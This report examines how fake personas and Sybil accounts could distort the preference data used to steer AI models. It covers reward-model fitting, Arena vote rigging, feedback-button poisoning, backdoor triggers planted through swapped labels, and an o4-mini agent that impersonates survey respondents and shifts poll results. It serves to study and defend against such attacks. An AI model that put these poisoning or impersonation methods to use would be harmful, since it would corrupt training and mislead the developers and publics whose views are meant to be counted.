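# Protecting the public preference data used to steer AI models from mass fake personas

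## What is collective preference data, and what is a Sybil attack?

Collective preference data are the ratings, survey answers, votes and proposed rules that AI developers gather from many people to shape how a model behaves. In a Sybil attack on these data, one actor takes part many times under identities that the organisers count as separate people. Developers treat the totals as evidence of what a public wants, but this is valid only if each response comes from a different person. Language models, which the data are used to steer, can also write the profiles, histories and opinions that make an invented participant believable.

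### How an answer reaches a model

The most established way to steer a model with people's preferences is to collect ratings. A developer shows someone two answers to the same prompt and asks them to choose the better one, rank them or score them. Developers and researchers have found raters through marketplaces and contractors such as Mechanical Turk, Upwork and Scale AI. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes how the developer then fits a reward model, a neural network that gives each answer a single score, so that the scores reproduce the raters' choices as closely as possible. The reward model then takes the raters' place, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model towards answers that it scores highly.

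The usual fitting rule, the Bradley–Terry model, makes the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the gap between their scores, r_A and r_B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose 100 people compare A with B and 40 prefer A. The best-fitting gap is ln(40/60), about −0.41, and training favours B. With 50 more votes for A, the gap becomes ln(90/60), about +0.41, and training favours A. The formula gives the same result whether those 50 votes came from 50 people or from one. The effect is harder to predict in practice than in this example, because real datasets seldom have 100 votes on one pair and the network generalises from each judgement to similar answers.

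Survey answers go through more steps before they influence a model, and people can stop them along the way. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant ranked four candidate answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained the rankings. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's public rulebook for its models. The model's rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. Where they differed, OpenAI drafted changes to the Spec, partly with an automated loop and partly by having a researcher read the responses. Internal reviewers adopted some of the proposals, deferred others and set the rest aside.

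A change to the Spec matters because OpenAI trains its models towards the document and evaluates them against it, according to the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). In the same post, OpenAI credits many past changes to public feedback, including feedback forms and published criticism. Those channels are open to people OpenAI did not recruit. OpenAI was still seeking public feedback in October 2026, when it rewrote the Spec and asked the public where they disagreed with the new balance, as *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reported.

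The public can also write rules for an AI model. *Collective Constitutional AI* describes an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. The survey firm PureSpectrum recruited about 1,000 American adults, who contributed 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. From the 275 statements left after moderation, the team kept only those with enough agreement within both of the opinion groups that Polis had found, merged overlapping ones, and reworded the result as principles of the form "Choose the response that is more X."

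Those principles entered a model through rule-based training, which Anthropic calls Constitutional AI. For each prompt, a grader model receives two answers and a principle, and picks the answer that fits the principle better. These picks then replace human comparisons in training a reward model. One accepted principle can therefore determine the outcome of many comparisons that no participant saw.

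Anthropic used the public's principles to train a small research model. It wrote the constitution for its mainline Claude models itself, with feedback from outside experts. That constitution, published in January 2026, explains its reasons at length, whereas the earlier one listed principles. Anthropic uses it at several stages of training, including to generate training conversations and rank answers. Constitutions therefore now have a broad influence on models, but the public has helped write them mostly in experiments.

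### Sybils, and why testing cannot shut them out

A Sybil is an extra identity that someone controls and the organisers count as a separate person. The name comes from the book *Sybil*, about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities. A fake persona is a Sybil with a believable profile, history and set of opinions, which today a language model usually writes.

The term and the basic theory come from research on peer-to-peer networks, in which many computers share storage or work with nobody in charge. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur proved that such a system cannot exclude Sybils without a trusted authority to vouch for identities, except under special assumptions that he thought no large system could meet.

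Douceur reasoned that an organiser who knows participants only through their messages can see only their names. The organiser can confirm that two names belong to two people only if together they do something that one person could not do alone. Any test must therefore use up a scarce resource, such as computing power, storage or bandwidth, and he showed several ways such tests fail.

Participants have unequal resources, and the test has to be easy enough for the honest participant with the fewest resources to pass. An attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can therefore pass it under ρ names. The problem is worse if the organiser tests people as they arrive, because an attacker can then reuse the same resources to pass under any number of names.

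Letting members vouch for newcomers does not help. If any q accepted members can admit someone, an attacker who gets q identities past the direct test can use them to admit as many more as it likes. Even an attacker with minimal resources can gain extra identities if honest members run their tests at different times, because it can present a different identity to each group of q members. With 1,000 honest members and a rule that ten must vouch for each newcomer, one participant could get 100 identities accepted.

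To avoid these failures and keep Sybils out, all participants would need nearly identical resources, and the whole system would have to test every identity at the same moment. The number of participants required to vouch for an identity would also have to exceed the number of dishonest participants in the whole system.

An AI consultation also implicitly tests its participants when it asks them for a considered paragraph. Writing one takes time and thought, and for most of the history of public consultation it took roughly the same effort from everyone. Someone using a language model can produce the paragraph with almost no effort. In Douceur's terms, ρ becomes very large for the kind of task that organisers used to rely on to recognise a person.

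The result concerns keeping Sybils out altogether and does not rule out limiting what they can do. Douceur noted that if a system can withstand a fraction φ of bad identities, and each bad participant can pass as g identities, then it can still withstand a fraction φ/g of bad participants, and that this may be enough for some systems. Limiting what fake accounts gain while they stay is called Sybil tolerance, as distinct from Sybil detection, which means finding them.

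A trusted authority doesn't remove the difficulty either. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, Douceur proved that only trusted certification could eliminate Sybils completely, but gave no method for ensuring that each participant gets exactly one certificate. Personhood credentials are a recent attempt at such a method. They are digital proofs that the holder is a real person with only one such credential from that issuer.

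Many systems rely implicitly on an authority. Douceur's example was a storage network that identified machines partly by their internet addresses, and so depended on whoever assigned the addresses. He warned that an unrelated change in such a mechanism could undo the security of everything that relied on it. A developer who buys a sample from a survey firm similarly depends on the firm's own checks for assurance that 1,000 responses came from 1,000 people.

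Social-graph defences use relationships between accounts as evidence. A social graph is a network of accounts linked by relationships such as friendships or endorsements. An attacker can create any number of Sybils and link them to one another freely, but a link between a Sybil and an honest participant, called an attack edge, requires that participant to accept the connection. If attack edges are scarce, only a few links connect even a large group of Sybils to the rest of the graph, and a method that follows random walks (paths that pick each next link at random) can exploit this bottleneck. Douceur's vouching rule counted vouchers but ignored their positions in the network, which social-graph defences take into account.

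### Crowds that are not Sybils

Whether responses come from a Sybil attack depends on how many people control the identities that submitted them. Organisers tend to suspect an attack when responses arrive in bulk, sound alike or read like machine output, but these signs are not conclusive.

One operator who runs a thousand accounts is carrying out a Sybil attack, whether a language model or a room of typists produces the text. A thousand people who each ask a chatbot to help them write a comment are honest participants, meaning real people taking part under one identity each. Their comments may look nearly identical, but the count of participants is still right. A filter for AI-written prose would exclude them and would miss an attacker who wrote by hand.

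Campaigns raise a similar difficulty. When a union or a church urges its members to answer a consultation and gives them a template, the result is a burst of matching responses from real people. The consultation's organisers may reasonably worry that the respondents no longer represent the wider public. This is a sampling problem, and checking that each respondent is a distinct person will not fix it. A member who copies the template is still a real participant, but one who gives or sells their login to someone else has supplied a Sybil, because the person who now controls the account already has an identity.

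Real people may also answer strategically. For example, someone ranking four candidate answers might put their second choice last because it is the strongest rival to their favourite. *Aggregation*, a chapter in a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, notes that raters may do this if they believe certain patterns of answers will serve them. The chapter also covers the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which applies to any rule that picks a single winner from rankings of three or more options, where every option can win and no one voter dictates the result. Under any such rule, there is some set of preferences for which a voter will do better by misreporting. Verifying that every participant is a distinct human being would therefore not eliminate strategic voting.

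Totals can mislead even when every participant is truthful. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) studied an organiser who uses people's past judgements to decide who judges which item. In one experiment, 104 people each truthfully judged three of 104 chatbot replies. The experiment held fixed each person's workload, the number of judgements per reply and the gender mix of each panel. The trained model flagged 15.64% of new replies as unsafe when assignments ignored past judgements, and 72.37% when assignments were chosen to push the number up. The effect varied a great deal (in a second split of the same data, the share rose only from 0% to 5.02%). Defences against Sybils protect the accuracy of the headcount, but an organiser can still produce a misleading result by choosing who judges what.

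### Cost, weight and turnout

How exposed a process is to Sybils depends on three quantities: what it costs to get one more identity accepted (c), how much weight each accepted identity carries relative to an honest participant (w), and how many honest people take part (H). If k Sybils get in, their share of the total weight is

s = kw / (kw + H)

and an attacker who wants a share s therefore needs k = sH / ((1 − s)w) identities, at a price of c times k. With 1,000 honest participants and equal weights, a tenth of the total takes about 111 Sybils and half of it takes 1,000. With 100,000 honest participants the same tenth takes about 11,100. Halving the cost of an identity halves the bill, and doubling honest turnout doubles it. What a given share achieves is a separate matter. A tenth of the votes can reverse a close result and will do nothing to a lopsided one.

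How hard it is to create a fake persona depends heavily on whom the organisers mean by "the public". In *Who is the public?*, Dai (2026) distinguishes the users of a product, people recruited for a study, and anyone who wishes to report something. An open form may require only an email address. Members of a recruited panel must pass the recruiter's checks, but they are also paid, typically up to $10 an hour in academic studies, according to Dai. Panels therefore attract people who run several accounts for the money and have no interest in steering a model.

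How much one person's input matters depends on the kind of data. One comparison in a large ratings dataset is a tiny part of the data used to fit the reward model, although an account that can submit unlimited ratings can have as much influence as many ordinary accounts. In Anthropic's experiment, the average participant cast 34 of the 38,252 votes, or about 0.09%. But those votes helped decide which principles a grader model would apply repeatedly, and Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, calls documents of that kind the highest-leverage point in alignment. A small share of the vote on rules may therefore be worth more to an attacker than the same share of a ratings dataset, if the resulting rule survives moderation and review.

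When fake accounts cost little to create and few real people take part, removing the fakes can leave very little data. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted? (2026)* examined ERC-8004, a system in which AI agents collect public ratings on blockchains, where anyone can open an account. It flagged reviewers whose accounts received money from a shared source. On the Base blockchain, about nine in ten reviewers fell into this group, compared with roughly 74% on Ethereum and 59% on a third blockchain, BSC. Shared funding is circumstantial evidence of a single owner, and the ratings are used to rank agents, not to train models. Still, removing the flagged ratings mainly left many agents with no ratings from which to compute a score, rather than raising or lowering scores.

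## How far can fake raters move a model trained on crowdsourced feedback?

A fake rater can influence a model only if a developer trains on the rating. Developers get ratings from hired workers, buttons in their own products, public rating sites and datasets released by others. Strangers can add ratings to some of these sources far more easily than to others.

### Who can submit a rating

Hired raters are the hardest group for one person to join under many names, because a contractor recruits them and the developer can compare their answers and drop anyone whose work looks wrong. Meta trains on ratings from hired annotators. Anthropic has also done so, and its public dataset of judgements about harmful answers came from crowdworkers. However, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that attackers could infiltrate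 the contractors who supply training data, though researchers have studied this less than attacks through the public web.

Anyone with an account can press a feedback button, and Meta has trained on these signals. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that predicts whether a Meta AI chatbot user will put a heart on an answer. OpenAI also updates its models with user feedback, according to *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), which cites the company's post about why GPT-4o had become sycophantic, or too eager to please. Anthropic collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on Claude's answers, and *Who's in Charge?* (2026) warns that training on such ratings could create bad incentives.

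Open rating sites let the public compare models from many developers. The best known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. IT之家's *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026) reported that Arena has sold evaluations based on its users' judgements since September 2025, and that buyers use these evaluations to choose and improve models. Votes on the site can therefore steer development even if no developer trains on them directly. A rival site, Yupp, closed in March 2026 after attracting more than 1.3 million users.

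Developers get some ratings second-hand. Arena has released a dataset of more than 100,000 votes, and researchers have published large collections of chat logs in which users' reactions can serve as a training signal. Anyone who downloads such a collection relies on whatever checks its collectors made. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found a real user in existing logs who praised a model for answers it gave after a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around its safety training). Researchers often train on public collections, as in most of the experiments below, but the large developers rarely disclose which ones they use.

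### What a fake vote does to a score

The Bradley–Terry model turns raters' choices into a gap between two answers' scores, r_A and r_B. When all the votes concern one pair, the gap that fits them best is

r_A − r_B = ln(votes for A / votes for B)

Suppose 1,000 honest raters compare answers A and B, and 600 prefer A. The gap between the answers' scores is ln(600/400), or about 0.41. If 100 fake raters choose B, the gap falls to ln(600/500), or about 0.18. With 200 fakes it disappears, and one more gives B the higher score, so training will favour it.

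The number of fake raters needed to erase a lead equals the size of the lead. If H honest raters vote and a share p of them prefer A, A leads by (2p − 1)H votes. With 1,000 honest raters, erasing the lead takes 20 fakes when 51% prefer A, 200 when 60% do, and 800 when 90% do.

This example overstates the honest raters' influence, because all 1,000 of them judge the same pair. Rando and Tramèr point out in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) that in Anthropic's harmlessness dataset, a single worker wrote each prompt and ranked the two answers. In such a system, nobody else votes on a fake rater's prompt. Honest raters counteract the fake vote only through their judgments on similar prompts, from which the reward model generalises. If few honest raters judged similar prompts, the effective H is small even in a large dataset.

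Feedback buttons are exposed because hardly anyone presses them. Users put hearts on about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages, and Han and colleagues raised that share to 10% in a training set of one million examples. An attacker who hands out hearts therefore competes only with the few messages that get them, not with all of the chatbot's traffic. But other signals limit the effect of hearts. Meta gave the heart score a weight of 0.1 or 0.3, alongside 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and trained the helpfulness and safety reward models on annotators' judgements.

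### Vote rigging on Chatbot Arena

Arena is a leaderboard rather than a training set, but it also computes its scores with the Bradley–Terry model, and many of its past votes are public. Researchers can therefore add fake votes to a copy of the real ones and see exactly what changes. A visitor to Arena enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site shows the models' names only after the vote, so an attacker who wants to favour one model must first recognise its answers.

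Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, tested 22 models and found that, for most of them, a simple classifier could tell from the words in an answer whether the model had written it, with more than 95% accuracy. They then used about 1.7 million past votes to simulate an attacker who targets one model and votes only when it seems to be present.

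| Change in rank | Fake votes | Comparisons viewed |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker casts few votes but has to go through many comparisons, because any given model seldom appears. If the site had no defences, the main expense would be about $440 to build the classifier. Huang and colleagues wrote the full cost of an attack with N actions as

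⌈N/m⌉ × c_account + N × c_action + c_detector

Here m is the number of actions the site allows per account, c_account is the price of an account, c_action is the price of one action, and c_detector is the one-off cost of the classifier. If the site allowed 100 comparisons per account, the climb from fifth to first would take 2,060 accounts. A limit per account therefore protects the site only to the extent that extra accounts are expensive, which is why Huang and colleagues recommended tying logins to an email address, social media profile or phone number.

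Arena already had bot protection, rate limits and checks for suspicious voters, and it discarded votes on answers that revealed a model's name. After Huang and colleagues reported the problem in August 2024, Arena worked with them on further measures and began adding logins and reCAPTCHA tests. The researchers did not expect these to stop a rich attacker, who could hire many people to vote, so they judged defences by how much they raised the cost of an attack. They estimated that rejecting repeated prompts, for example, would add about $2.20 per action, because the attacker would have to train a new classifier for each prompt.

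That estimate may be too high. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) built a classifier that worked even on prompts outside its training data. They also showed that an attacker does not have to wait for the chosen model to appear. Bradley–Terry scores depend on one another, so if a close rival loses to a third model, the rival's score falls and the chosen model can overtake it.

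Min and colleagues simulated fake voting on about 1.7 million past votes covering 129 models. With 20,000 fake votes, an attacker raised a chosen model by about four places on average when acting only on comparisons involving that model, and by about ten when using every comparison. Adding 100,000 votes from other users reduced the gain by only about one place. These figures assume that the attacker recognises every model. When half of the comparisons were unrecognisable, the gain from using every comparison fell to between four and six places. In a more realistic test, with 25 models and about 23,000 past votes, it averaged three to five places.

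The defences that Min and colleagues tried helped unevenly:

- Suspending users who gave the same response many times in a row removed 80% of the gain from an attacker who abstained whenever the chosen model was absent.
- A statistical test for unusual voters caught some strategies, but its detection rate fell to 20% against an attacker who made about a fifth of their votes look ordinary.
- Discarding votes that contradicted the models' past record does not depend on linking accounts to one another, so it still works when the attacker has many. It left a gain of six or seven places, and it also throws out honest votes for a surprising winner.

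*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), the newest study of this kind, tested what an attacker could do by adding up to 10,000 votes to a public set of just over 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. Some models rose by as many as 20 places, and for many of them a rise of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 added votes. The number of votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. Arena's text leaderboard has more than five million votes, so at the same rate a small rise there could take up to 100,000. Its code and search leaderboards are closer in size to the test data. For ethical reasons, Fleisig and colleagues did not test the attack on the live site.

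They also found an attack that involves no false votes. Someone who asks questions only in a language that suits one model, then votes for whichever answer people would prefer, can raise that model by up to 15 places. Checking for dishonest votes cannot catch this. Looking for unusual clusters of prompts might, although the attacker can choose a less obvious category than language.

A high rank on Arena is now worth more than when researchers first measured these attacks. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that every major lab uses the leaderboard, and that by June 2026 its paid evaluations were bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), the company raised $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion. It has also added a ranking for alignment, which covers whether models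 take actions nobody asked for or falsely claim to have finished work. Arena still invites the public to compare models and vote.

### From a distorted score to a changed model

To change a language model trained by the usual method, fake ratings must first distort the reward model, and the distortion must then survive reinforcement learning. Rando and Tramèr found in 2023 that the reward model is much easier to corrupt than the language model.

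"Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback" tested whether false preference labels could plant a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a secret trigger word. The researchers added the trigger to some of the prompts in Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons and swapped the labels on those prompts, so that the more harmful answer counted as the better one. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons (212 of them) cut the accuracy of a reward model with 7 billion parameters from 73% to 43% on prompts with the trigger. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts did not suffer, so a routine evaluation would have missed the change. The backdoor reached the finished language model only when the researchers poisoned about 5% of the comparisons, or more than 2,000. A rate of 3% was enough if the attacker concentrated on one topic, or if training made two passes over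 the data instead of one. These results assumed that the developer made no quality checks and used the same prompts to train the reward model and the language model.

Later studies reported lower thresholds. *SAFER* (2025) cites two of them. In one, poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to plant backdoors through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In the other, swapping 0.3% of the labels manipulated a reward model. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that PoisonBench, a test of many models, found a log-linear relation between the share of poisoned data and the models' behaviour, with effects visible even at small shares.

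These percentages do not translate directly into numbers of fake raters. The attacker who swapped 0.3% of the labels chose which ones to swap by running calculations on the data. A fake persona hired as a rater sees only the comparisons the developer assigns, and a fake user can only add new ones. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) also distinguishes attackers who swap labels from those who add data, and cites a theoretical analysis by Nika and colleagues in which an attacker who adds comparisons may need many of them.

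A model can also learn poisoned comparisons without acting on them much. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes DPO training in which 10% of the pairs were poisoned. Afterwards, a Pythia model preferred the attacker's answer in 98.7% of those pairs, up from 6.5%, and a Qwen model did so in 99.6%, up from 1.3%. The attack also worked more often on new prompts than it had before training, but its success on them was still limited. This may be because DPO teaches a model to rank one answer above another, which does not necessarily make the model likely to write the higher-ranked answer.

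### Planting false claims with a feedback button

The attackers in those experiments could edit the training data. A chatbot user controls only the prompt and the rating, because the model writes the answer. Hillel and colleagues tested whether that is enough to change a model's behavior. They used prompts that sometimes made a model state a falsehood, rated the false answers positively, and mixed these ratings with ordinary feedback. The attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 training examples. The main results come from Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, trained with KTO, a method that learns from individual likes and dislikes.

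| Planted content | Chosen in a two-option question | Produced in answer to an open question |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about an invented animal | rose from 5% to between 51% and 65% | little effect |
| False financial news | rose from 34% to 81% | little effect |
| Insecure computer code | rose to 53% | 60% |

The right-hand column matters more, because people mostly ask chatbots open questions. On those questions, the model reverted to what it had learned earlier, even when the attacker supplied 2,000 of 5,000 examples. When the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000, the planted claim appeared in 16% of answers. Insecure code was easier to plant, perhaps because the model could already write it and training only had to make it more likely to do so.

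The training method also made a large difference. When Hillel and colleagues repeated the test on the invented animal with DPO, the planted claim appeared in 11% of two-option answers and 5% of open ones. These figures are much lower than those under KTO, although the researchers describe the effects as comparable.

Hillel and colleagues present this as an attack one ordinary user could carry out. Fake personas would help the attacker mainly by hiding the campaign. In a real product, a single account that submitted 200 ratings about the same strange claim would be easy to spot. The same ratings from 200 accounts with believable histories would be much harder to tell apart from the odd things real people say to chatbots.

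### Do the results carry over to frontier models?

The difficulty of an attack depends largely on whether it requires a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of examples. If an attacker must control 5% of the data, poisoning a dataset of a million comparisons takes 50,000 fake ones. But if 200 examples are enough at any scale, collecting more data gives no protection.

The strongest evidence that an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned examples, rather than a fixed share of the data, comes from Souly and colleagues. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted a backdoor that made them produce gibberish when given a trigger. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. 100 documents were too few. They found the same pattern when they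 fine-tuned existing models on example answers, but they did not test comparisons or ratings. Hillel and colleagues found something similar for feedback. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, their model still picked the false financial news 73% of the time.

Other results suggest that the share of fake ratings matters. Fleisig and colleagues needed more fake votes as the leaderboard grew. Rando and Tramèr concluded that the share of poisoned data mattered more than the number of poisoned examples, because two passes over data that was 3% poisoned produced a weaker backdoor than one pass over data that was 5% poisoned. But a second pass only repeats the same clean and poisoned examples, so this comparison is weak evidence of what happens when a developer adds new honest ratings.

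These findings are compatible if the influence of fake raters depends on how much honest feedback addresses the same point. Fakes who try to overturn a preference that many honest raters express must outvote them, so the number of fakes needed rises with the number of honest raters, as in the Bradley–Terry example. Fakes who plant a secret trigger or an invented animal meet almost no opposition, because no honest rater has said anything about it. Hillel and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their own results. If it is right, questions that many people rate are fairly well protected, but rare topics, languages with few raters and new issues with little feedback are exposed.

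Model size made little difference in the range researchers tested. Rando and Tramèr had to poison about the same share of the feedback for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Frontier models are much larger, however, and none of these experiments trained one on poisoned feedback. Souly and colleagues repeated some of their fine-tuning tests on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older commercial model. Hillel and colleagues used GPT-5 only to check that their prompts would draw out the false statement, which they did 43% of the time.

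Developers also train frontier models in several stages, some of which use no ratings. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that when a fixed rule scores the answers, as with a mathematics problem that has a known solution, an attacker has no preference labels to corrupt. Scoring by rule protects a model's skills better than its tone or its stance on disputed questions, where no rule can mark an answer correct.

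Filtering is the largest unknown. Rando and Tramèr assumed no filtering, and Hillel and colleagues could not evaluate the safeguards in commercial systems. Meta's experience suggests that the assumption is not absurd, since Han and colleagues tried a light safety filter on the heart data, saw only a marginal benefit, and kept the adversarial examples. They relied on the separate safety score to counteract any push towards unsafe answers. That score would work against fake ratings that reward dangerous advice, but it would do little about those that reward praise for a company or a slanted account of a tax proposal, which no safety rule forbids. Training rules that limit each rater's influence might help with those ratings.

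### Has anyone attacked a production model this way?

There appears to be no public record of fake raters attacking the feedback on a production model. When Huang and colleagues published their study in January 2025, Chatbot Arena's operators knew of no attempt to manipulate its leaderboard. Han and colleagues describe the feedback from Meta's users as occasionally adversarial, but they do not report a coordinated campaign. The lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, because developers seldom publish their feedback logs and a competent attacker would spread the ratings over many accounts to look like ordinary use.

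Ordinary feedback has changed models in live use. In Meta's live test, which gave each version at least a million prompts, the version that put the most weight on heart reactions received 28% more of them than the version that put no weight on them. Its tone also became more bubbly, and Han and colleagues warn that optimising too hard for hearts can produce repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Honest users can also reward behaviour that is bad for them. *Who's in Charge?* found that Claude's users gave favourable ratings to conversations that could disempower them, for instance by leaving them with false beliefs. Fake accounts that pushed a model in a direction honest users already favour would be especially hard to detect.

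## How exposed are public surveys and open consultations?

Ratings go into training in bulk, but people usually read survey answers and public comments before the company changes a model. To influence the model, a fake participant has to shift a summary that someone at the company will act on. How hard this is depends mainly on whether the organiser recruits participants or lets anyone respond.

### OpenAI's survey and the Global Dialogues

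OpenAI changed its Model Spec, the rules for how its models should behave, in response to its collective alignment survey of August 2025. OpenAI chose prompts from areas where people reasonably disagree about what a model should do and used models to generate candidate answers. About 1,000 participants ranked the answers without reading the Model Spec. About a third of them lived in the United States, and all had to read English, though they could explain their rankings in their own language. Their rankings differed from the Spec mainly on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

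OpenAI sorted the resulting proposals into two groups. Some clarified loose wording where participants already agreed with the Spec's intent. Others changed a principle, and OpenAI was less willing to adopt a change the higher the rule ranked in the Spec's order of authority. Its reviewers also considered risks that the rankings could not reveal, such as whether a permissive rule would allow mass manipulation. OpenAI later explained that staff from many departments approve the final text. A bloc of fake participants could therefore get a proposal reviewed but could not enact it. This review protects the Spec better against strange proposals than against plausible ones, because reviewers have little reason to refuse a sensible change that appears to have public support.

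In its account of the survey, OpenAI does not name a panel company or describe any checks for bots or repeat participants. OpenAI or its recruiter may well have made such checks. OpenAI lists limitations such as the small sample and the English requirement, but does not mention fraud among them.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) gave more detail on the data in January 2026, releasing the criteria that participants had used to judge answers. For each prompt, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to 10 and could add their own. The researchers then used language models to remove criteria that ignored the instructions (such as "+1"), contradicted themselves or had little to do with the prompt, which left about 15,000. This kind of cleaning catches careless participants, but a fake persona whose answers come from a language model would pass it easily, probably more often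 than a real participant writing in a hurry.

The scoring rule in CoVal also affects how much a fake participant could achieve. When a chatbot's answer satisfies a criterion, the criterion contributes

mean rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

to the answer's score, before the researchers rescale the total. Suppose 16 people rate a criterion and give it 5 on average. It contributes 5 × 2 = 10. A criterion that one participant writes and rates at 10 also contributes 10, because nobody else saw the written-in criteria. The fourth root weakens an attacker who piles fakes onto one criterion, since 16 times as many raters only double its weight. It does much less against an attacker whose fakes each write a new one. Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version, which merges duplicates and keeps up to four highly rated criteria per prompt after human review. They present both versions mainly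 as research tools.

The scores were tested on 982 people, of whom 685 had taken part in the original survey and 297 were new. Inviting people back is good for research, but it would have given any fake account that got past the recruiter the first time a second chance to take part.

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which worked with Anthropic on its public constitution, runs a larger and more regular survey. According to CIP's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, seven rounds reached more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. Participants spend 15 to 60 minutes answering questions and responding to one another's views. CIP hopes to use the results to steer model development and AI policy. CIP's *Global Dialogues* lists Remesh, which makes software for group discussions, and Prolific, which recruits people for online studies, as partners.

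Prolific describes a sample of 1,000 people. In regions where it has many members, it stratified the sample by sex and country. Where participants were scarce, it let people from any country in the region join on a first-come, first-served basis. Fake personas could probably take those places most easily, since an automated account can respond as soon as a study opens. Each one would also have more influence on the results there, because a report on regional differences may rest on only a few dozen people from such a region.

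CIP relies on Prolific to know who its participants are, so the security of the survey is largely the security of the panel.

### An AI respondent that passes the usual checks

Survey researchers have long screened respondents with attention checks, questions that a careless person or a crude script will get wrong. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, tested whether these checks stop a language model. He gave OpenAI's o4-mini a general instruction to answer as a person would, an invented person to play, and a memory of that person's earlier answers. He repeated each main experiment with 300 invented people, whose ages, incomes and other traits he drew at random using census figures.

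The agent made 10 mistakes in 6,000 attempts at 20 attention checks, a pass rate of 99.8%. It never claimed to have done something impossible, such as visiting the moon. Some researchers try to expose models with tasks easy for a machine but hard for a person, like reciting the Constitution. The agent declined 97.7% of those. Its answers were also consistent with one another. For example, the rent it reported rose with income, and when it answered as a parent over 65, it reported spending no time at its children's sports matches.

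Westwood then told the agent to favour a political party but to report each invented person's own affiliation accurately, so the partisan make-up of the sample looked normal. Without instructions to favour a party, 38.3% of the invented people chose the Republican for president in 2028. That share rose to 97.3% under the pro-Republican instruction and fell to 1% under the pro-Democratic one.

To see how many such respondents it would take to change a poll's result, he used seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, averaging 1,599 respondents each. Adding between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have reversed the lead, and adding between 55 and 97 would have put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error.

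These numbers are small because the race was close. Ten to 52 people are about 0.6% to 3.3% of an average sample. As with ratings, an attacker only has to cancel the lead, so contested questions require the fewest fakes. These are often the questions where developers most want public guidance.

In most trials of his experiment, Westwood sent the questions straight to the model and skipped the software that fills in the web page. He showed separately that the whole system could complete a survey, but the pass rates measure the quality of the answers and are little evidence of whether a panel would notice odd behaviour on the page. He also did not enrol invented people in a panel. He points out that an attacker must create or acquire accounts and then get the panel to select them. For this reason, he expects polls that recruit from address lists or random telephone numbers to be largely immune.

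### The panel industry's reply

Panel companies and some survey researchers have pointed to that gap. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that he treated three different problems as one. A person may use a chatbot to help with an answer, or give an agent the survey link and let it complete the survey. They consider it much harder for an agent to operate inside a panel without human help, build up a credible history and go undetected through many surveys. Prolific and CloudResearch, another recruitment company, track members' devices and behaviour over time, and Westwood did not test an agent against that tracking.

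This is a fair criticism, but an attacker doesn't need to solve the hardest version of the problem. Someone who wants to distort one consultation can open the accounts personally, prove an identity where the panel asks for it, and use software only to answer the survey they are targeting. Rothschild and colleagues also have a stake in the answer, since they disclose that one of them works for Prolific and that Rothschild used to advise it. *PNAS*, the journal that published Westwood's paper, rejected their reply in May 2026.

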